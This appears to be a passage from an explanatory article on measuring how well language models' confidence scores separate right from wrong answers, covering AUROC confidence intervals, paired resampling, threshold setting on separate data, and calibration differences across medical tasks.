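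The only GPT-6 Sol answer marked wrong may have been right. The question asked for the most effective way to prevent hip fractures. The official answer, more than a decade old, was physical activity, while GPT-6 Sol and several other models chose a class of bone-strengthening drugs. An AUROC for GPT-6 Sol would have depended entirely on that one label.

This problem grows as models improve. A model that is right 99% of the time makes about 50 errors on 5,000 questions. Harder questions produce more errors, but an AUROC measured on them may not hold for everyday use.

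Small tests give imprecise estimates of AUROC, even when they include enough errors to calculate it. Microsoft-Decision-1's AUROC of 0.811 has a 95% confidence interval from 0.679 to 0.922, so 52 cases are too few to show whether it ranks its answers better than Clef, another probability-only model, which scored 0.800. To compare two predictors on the same answers, an evaluator should repeatedly resample the questions, recalculate both AUROCs each time, and use the differences to calculate a confidence interval. Several answers to the same question aren't independent, so they should be kept together in the resampling.

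An interval can also leave out some sources of uncertainty. The intervals in the sampling study come from redrawing the models' responses to a fixed set of questions. They show how much AUROC would change if the same models answered the same questions again, but not the uncertainty from having only 60 AIME problems.

#### Set thresholds on separate data

An operator should choose the threshold on one set of labelled answers and measure coverage and risk on another. Phillips and colleagues did this for target risks from 5% to 30%, and averaged the absolute gap between each target and the risk on the test questions. For Ministral 8B on biomedical questions, entropy-based scores alone couldn't bring risk down to 15% at any useful coverage. When they set the threshold for a stricter target, the actual risk stayed well above that target. Adding the probe brought the risk much closer.

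Phillips and colleagues' average counts a risk below the target as being as bad as one above it, so an operator who mainly wants to avoid excess errors should look at risks above and below the target separately. They also trained the combined score on the same examples as the probe, which may make the combination look slightly better than it is.

A threshold that works on one task may fail on another, even in the same specialty. In the rheumatology study, a model called Jev had an ECE of 0.010 on the English exam questions, and 98.5% of its answers with a probability of at least 0.90 were right. On the patient descriptions, its ECE was 0.174, and only 11 of its 13 diagnoses above the same threshold were right. GPT-6 Sol got all 23 of its diagnoses above the threshold right, but the confidence interval for its accuracy on them has a lower bound of 85.7%.
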